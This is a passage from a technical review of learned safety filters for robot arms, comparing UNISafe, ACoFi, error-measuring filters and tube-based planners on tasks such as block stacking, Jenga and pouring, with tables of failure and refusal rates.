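Calibration made both versions equally safe, but with the camera alone the robot refused 82% of the harmless pours. Changing the threshold gives the robot no information about what is in the bottle, so fewer spills mean more unnecessary stops. The 12% target also assumes that new pours resemble the recorded ones, which might not be true with a different task policy.

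The wax and rice experiments show different weaknesses in the learned filter and the shield, but because the tasks differ, they don't show which method copes better with missing information. The learned filter depends on the model both to detect danger and to learn an escape, and the escape failed. The shield has a fixed escape and can fail only by using it at the wrong time. Planned recovery resembles the learned filter in this respect, because it would use the same faulty predictions to compare lifting the pan with leaving it.

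A model-free recovery policy couldn't observe the temperature or the rice either. In the rice data, half the bottles were empty, so a well-trained critic should rate a steep tilt as roughly 50% risky whatever the bottle contains. This estimate would be more cautious than the world model's, but it would also stop the robot from pouring with an empty bottle.

### When the encoder drops the danger

Sometimes the danger is visible in the image but missing from the latent state. Mootz and colleagues propose a way to measure the effect of this omission, using only logged transitions with safety labels. They group similar latent states into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins, which gives 900 cells. Their measure, overlap, is the share of safe transitions that are in a cell with at least one dangerous transition.

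Consider a filter that makes a single decision for each cell. To let no dangerous transition through, it has to refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse. Suppose the log contains 100 safe transitions in three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Dangerous transitions | Decision |
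|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | Refuse |
| C | 20 | 15 | Refuse |

The overlap is 50%, and a single dangerous transition in cell B accounts for more than half of it. The overlap also depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero even for a useless encoder, so the overlap is meaningful only for comparing encoders with the same number of cells.

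Mootz and colleagues calculated the overlap for the three filters they compared in the ball maze. The table gives each filter's overlap, the share of block-related dangers it accepted, and the results of running the planner. "Stopped" means that the robot neither reached a reachable goal nor hit anything.

| Filter's encoder | Overlap | Block dangers accepted | Stopped | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
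|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 15% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 12% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 3% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap, and its filter stopped the robot much less often. That filter also allowed more collisions with walls than the other two, which avoided walls partly by stopping the robot. Using 50 or 200 clusters instead of 100 changed the overlap, but the separate encoder still had the lowest.

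When the researchers moved only the block, the ordinary world model's latent state changed by about 0.001% of the typical distance between different dangerous scenes, compared with 88% with the separate encoder. A block that never moves matters little for predicting the next latent state, which may be why the ordinary model's encoder left it out.

With conformal calibration, a robot could meet its overall safety target and still miss one particular kind of accident. All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, as intended. But most dangers in the maze come from the walls, and the filter with the ordinary world model offset the dangerous actions it accepted around the block by being stricter elsewhere.

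A filter can be less strict than this even when the overlap is high. The filters in the experiment used trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell. The filter with the ordinary world model refused 30% of safe actions, even though its overlap was more than 96%. The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier learned. A classifier that received the block's exact position had all the information it needed, but it still refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder.

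An obstacle missing from the latent state affects planned recovery and policies trained in a world model in much the same way, because both use the latent states that the model predicts. If the encoder omits a block, for example, predicting further ahead doesn't help. Comparing predictions with new images doesn't reveal the problem either, because the encoder leaves the block out of both.

Model-free recovery has an advantage here because its image critic learns from violation labels, much like the separate safety encoder. The critic still needs enough examples of each kind of violation. A planner could use such a critic to check its first action against the current image, but it would need a model that also predicts how the safety encoder's output will change to check later steps.

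## Measuring prediction error and acting on it

A robot can't check a prediction before it acts, but it can estimate how well its training data support the prediction and treat poorly supported predictions as dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy use this idea in UNISafe, a latent safety filter whose fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions as well as known failures (*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*).

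### Measuring unfamiliarity with an ensemble

UNISafe starts from a trained world model. For the manipulation tasks, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy then train five extra networks to predict the model's next latent state from the current one and an action. These networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. As in PETS, their predictions tend to differ where data are missing, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

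To separate missing data from randomness, each network outputs a variance as well as a mean, and the filter calculates the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(mixture of the five predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the Rényi entropy, −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which is larger when the distribution p is more spread out. The first term measures the total uncertainty, and the second measures the randomness that the networks predict individually. The difference, u, is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the networks.

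Suppose two networks predict where a block will end up, and their means are 1 cm apart. If both predict a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.12. If both predict a standard deviation of only 0.2 cm, u rises to 0.69, because the predicted randomness is too small to explain the gap.

UNISafe then changes the failure score that the reachability equation uses:

new score = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's score, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. If u is above ε, the second term is negative and the transition counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. When the car in the example drives into a rectangular obstacle and reappears outside it, the jump should then count as a failure. This gives the fallback policy an incentive to choose an escape that the recordings support.

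### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on familiar data alone, because no one can label transitions that are missing from the data. They hold back some recordings from training and, for each one, find the uncertainty value that only a small share of its steps, say 5%, exceed. With 99 held-out recordings and a chosen error rate of 5%, ε is the 95th smallest of the 99 values.

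This works because, if a new recording comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which puts it at or below the threshold. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order of the recordings carries no information. The steps within a recording don't satisfy it, since each depends on the one before, so the method ranks whole recordings.

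The threshold limits false alarms so that, in at least 95% of familiar recordings, no more than 5% of the steps will exceed it. This guarantee doesn't cover what share of unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch or how accurate the model is on familiar ones. It also doesn't cover errors in the value function and the fallback policy, so failures are still possible. Running the filter changes where the robot goes, so new attempts may not resemble the held-out recordings.

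The calibration still seems useful in practice. In the car task with no data from the forbidden area, the calibrated filter detected 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced detection to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased detection by only one percentage point and reduced acceptance of safe states to 85%.

### Pulling a block from a stack

In the closest available comparison of model-free and model-based recovery learned from the same data on a visual manipulation task, a simulated arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy collected the 3,000 training recordings by running the task policy, which had learned the task with a mild penalty for failures. The table compares CQL, COMBO and the ordinary latent filter, and also includes UNISafe, its variants and a filter trained only on successes.

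| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL (model-free, conservative) | 33% | 63% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO (conservative, with predicted transitions) | 41% | 47% | 12% | 55% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
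| UNISafe, density model instead of ensemble disagreement | 24% | 66% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 25% | 64% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, variance of the predicted means | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe failed in 20% of trials, compared with 30% for the ordinary latent filter. With 1,000 trials per filter, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, although retraining the filters might shift the results by more than that. The share of unfinished tasks rose by seven points and the share of safe successes by four, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks.

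The ordinary latent filter was not clearly better than model-free CQL, so imagining the outcomes of actions seems to have brought little benefit by itself in this task. The larger gain came from training the fallback policy to avoid predictions that the data don't support. A model-free filter might gain something similar from an ensemble of critics, but the table doesn't include one, so we can't tell from it how much of UNISafe's advantage depends on having a world model.

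The filter trained only on successes did surprisingly well, performing about as well as the ordinary latent filter, which also learned from failures. It had no failure labels and treated everything unlike a successful attempt as a failure, which is close to the idea behind latent safe sets. The failure recordings seem to have helped mainly when combined with the uncertainty threshold.

### The Jenga tower

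For the test on a real arm, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy used 720 recordings of a Jenga tower. In 480 of them the arm extracted the block and placed it on top, in 90 the tower collapsed, and in the other 150 the arm moved at random without touching anything.

An operator then controlled the arm with the filter running. UNISafe let the operator tilt the block and work it loose, which requires delicate contact, but intervened when the operator moved erratically. The ordinary latent filter rated some of the same movements as safe, and the tower fell.

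The researchers also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer toppled it again with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter, though the paper shows the rates only in a chart. The test is limited because the recorded actions don't respond to anything the filter does. Since every sequence had ended in a collapse, the replays couldn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded.

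### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement is only indirect evidence of an error. Five networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and u is then low.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied how this happens in the type of world model that UNISafe uses. They trained models on four simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and predicted 50 steps ahead. They then ran the same actions in the simulator to get the body's true positions. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing.

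The likely reason is that the imagined states drifted towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree with each other even though the robot is actually in a different state. In a comparison model that predicted physical measurements instead of latent states, predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable and the disagreement stayed high. This is another reason to doubt that PETS, which succeeded at lifting blocks when given coordinates, would do as well with camera images. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how these models learn their latent space, and that a better measure of uncertainty would therefore not solve it.

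UNISafe partly protects against this. Its reachability value keeps the worst step along a path, so a single step above the threshold marks the whole path as unsafe, even if everything after it looks familiar. The protection fails if the prediction drifts gradually and no single step exceeds the threshold. None of the four tasks involved handling objects, so it is unclear how often this happens in manipulation.

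### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

Ordinary conformal calibration fixes a threshold before the robot starts. Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting it according to the errors the robot observes. Suppose the robot predicts an interval for some quantity at each step, and the interval should miss the true value 20% of the time. After each step, the method updates a working error rate α_t:

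α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

α is the target of 0.2, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ controls the speed of the adjustment. With λ at 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance out when one step in five is a miss.

The long-run miss rate approaches the target even if conditions change, without assuming exchangeability, but the guarantee is weak for a short manipulation task. If α_t starts at 0.2, the miss rate after T steps differs from the target by at most 17/T. This bound is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100 steps, which a robot acting 15 times a second completes in under seven seconds.

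*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this to latent safety filters. Its method, ACoFi, monitors the safety value of each action. When the next image arrives, ACoFi recalculates the value and records how much the earlier estimate exceeded it. The more the filter has overestimated, the higher the value the next task action needs. If misses become frequent enough, the interval becomes infinitely wide and the fallback policy takes over.

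In the long run, at most a fraction α of all steps are task actions that lead to a learned value below the safety margin. This limits real accidents only as far as the learned value is accurate, so Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft.

ACoFi was tested in a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, using 25 runs of 1,000 steps. With a fixed threshold, the car spent an average of 140 steps per run in states with an unsafe learned value. With ACoFi, it spent between 20 and 54, depending on α. These counts again come from the learned value, not from actual collisions. The value function was also trained on the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which a robot handling blocks would rarely have.

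### Comparing each prediction with the next image

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal show that both UNISafe and ACoFi can miss a serious error. They trained a simulated car's world model on 1,500 recordings made on normal ground. In the test, the car crossed a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast, with an obstacle ahead.

The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the slippery area. This is expected, because it depends only on the latent state and the action. Unless the slippery ground makes the latent state unfamiliar, the networks in the ensemble predict what they would predict on normal ground. ACoFi didn't respond either. Its recorded overestimate stayed at zero for several steps because the old and new estimates came from the same value function, which was trained in the faulty world model, so they agreed with each other even though both were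 wrong about the car. The car hit the obstacle with both methods.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error of the world model directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new image and measures the distance between this latent state and the one the model had predicted.
2. It adds the distance to a list of past errors and uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius.
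3. It predicts the latent state that the task policy's next action would lead to.
4. It searches within the radius around this prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
5. It allows the action only if this lowest value is still above the safety threshold.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.15. An ordinary filter would allow the action. But if recent predictions have been poor, the radius may be large enough to include a state with a value of 0.1, in which case the fallback policy takes over. In the slippery area, the measured error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

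A very large radius would include latent states that don't correspond to any real scene. Cao and Bansal therefore cap it using conformal calibration on held-out recordings. The robot starts each run with the largest radius because it hasn't observed any errors yet.

The proven limit on how often the error exceeds the radius is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, it is 30% of the steps plus 17/T, with a probability of at least 95%. For the real arm, the figures are 45% plus 17/T and 75%. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may be false if those recordings contain no recovery actions.

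The measured error may be too small. In this kind of world model, the encoder combines the new image with the previous prediction, which could pull its output towards that prediction. A block that the encoder leaves out of the latent state also doesn't contribute to the error.

### Tests with a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and an ordinary latent safety filter on two manipulation tasks. In simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted recordings, 1,286 of which ended in failure.

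When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others. In one example, the ordinary filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The new filter intervened earlier, and the arm then placed the globe on the shelf. The worst latent state the new filter had found decoded to an image of the vase falling over.

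They then deliberately made the model less accurate by changing the length of its time step or giving it images two or four steps old. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The new filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than ACoFi and the ordinary filter, although it left more tasks unfinished than before. These disturbances favor the new filter because they create the kind of gap it measures, between predicted and encoded latent states.

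In the real-arm experiment, the task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. They then replayed 20 successful and 20 failed action sequences with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed attempts that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Normal | Many with every filter |
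| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with ACoFi and the ordinary filter |
| Images ten steps old | Many with the new filter, at most half as many with any other |

The ensemble did well under the sudden jerk because the movement was unlike anything in the recordings and the networks' predictions disagreed. With delayed images, each latent state resembled those in the recordings even though it was out of date, and the disagreement stayed below the threshold. The exact ratio between the filters is uncertain because there were only 20 failed sequences per condition.

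The search for the worst latent state slowed the filter to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. That was fast enough for this robot, which had 67 milliseconds for each action.

### Building the error bounds into the planner

A filter checks one proposed action at a time. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) instead plan several steps ahead in latent space and leave a margin for prediction errors at every step.

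The method first measures how far the dynamics model's one-step predictions are from the encoded results in held-out transitions. The model may predict the gripper's position accurately but the bending of a rope poorly, so a network learns the shape of the likely error for each latent state and action. Conformal calibration then sets the size of the error bound. To keep the total risk of exceeding the bound below δ over a plan of T steps, each step is allowed a risk of δ/T. For a ten-step plan with a total risk of 10%, that is 1% per step, and calibration needs at least 99 held-out transitions to produce a finite bound.

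The planner uses these bounds to calculate a region around the plan for each step, called a tube, that should contain the true latent state. The entire tube must avoid states that a calibrated classifier labels as violations, and must stay in the part of latent space that the calibration data cover. A plan can pass close to an obstacle where predictions are accurate, but must take a wider route where they aren't.

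The planner also decides in advance how the robot will correct deviations from the plan, which keeps the tube narrow. These corrections reduce the sensitivity L in the bound on compounding errors. For a one-step error of 0.05, lowering L from 1.2 to 0.8 would reduce the bound after ten steps from 1.3 to 0.22.

Nath and colleagues prove that the true latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires the errors during execution to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. This is a strong assumption, since a planner tends to pick plans that look good because of the model's errors. The researchers try to make it more plausible by collecting calibration data with varied starting states and goals. The controller must also be able to handle every error within the bounds, and the planner checks this using a linear approximation of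 the dynamics. Whether staying inside the tube is safe depends on the classifier's accuracy.

They tested the method in three simulated tasks, with about 35 trials each. The table gives the share of trials without a violation and, in brackets, the share that also reached the goal.

| Task | No constraint | Constraint without error bounds | Latent safety filter | Constraint with error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
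| Move a two-joint arm within a joint limit | 0% (0%) | 100% (97%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Carry a cube with the gripper below 9 cm | 0% (0%) | 31% (28%) | 0% (0%) | 94% (94%) |
| Move a rope around an obstacle with two arms | 54% (54%) | 69% (61%) | 37% (37%) | 100% (89%) |

The comparison between planners with and without error bounds is the most informative, because both use the same model and classifier and stay in the familiar region. The bounds made a large difference for the cube and the rope, where the planner without them often crossed the limit. The latent safety filter's results are harder to interpret. With the rope, it did worse than no filter, which suggests poor training or tuning more than a general weakness of such filters.

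The planner took 0.36 seconds to choose an action for the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope. The error bounds added little to this, since the planner without them took 0.35 and 0.60 seconds. Both versions are too slow to catch a block that has begun to tip. Nath and colleagues tested only one planner on real arms, the one without safety constraints.

### Refused actions, unfinished tasks and late warnings

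All these methods make the robot safer partly by making it do less. UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions in the block-plucking test, compared with 7% for the ordinary latent filter. In the driving task that Huriot and colleagues used, the car reached an average of 5.9 goals per run with no filter, 1.2 with a fixed threshold, and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi, so most of the drop came from having a filter at all.

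Whether more caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose a safe success in the block-plucking test is worth 1, an unfinished task is worth 0, and a toppled stack is worth −C. UNISafe then scores 0.72 − 0.20C on average, and the more cautious version, which uses the variance of the predicted means, scores 0.54 − 0.18C. The more cautious version is better only if C is above 9. C might be that high for glassware but is unlikely to be for wooden blocks, and the difference of two percentage points in failure rate could be due to chance.

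Cao and Bansal point out that a robot can continue after stopping, whereas a failure can be irreversible. But continuing depends on the task policy, which in their tests had never learned to resume after an override. A policy that keeps learning with relabelled actions, as in Recovery RL, might do better. UNISafe creates a different problem for a robot that is still learning. Huriot and colleagues note that it can block unfamiliar states that are safe, but the robot has to enter some of these states for them to become familiar.

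Acting on measured errors avoids this problem, but the robot can measure a prediction's error only after it acts. The slippery car still had enough room to turn when the first large error appeared. An arm pulling a jammed block may have no chance to correct its action if the first image that differs from the prediction already shows the tower falling. An ensemble can give a warning before the pull, but only if the pull looks unfamiliar, and a jammed block may look just like a loose one. In that case, the arm could first pull the block about a millimetre, which it can still undo, and compare the next image with the prediction before pulling harder.
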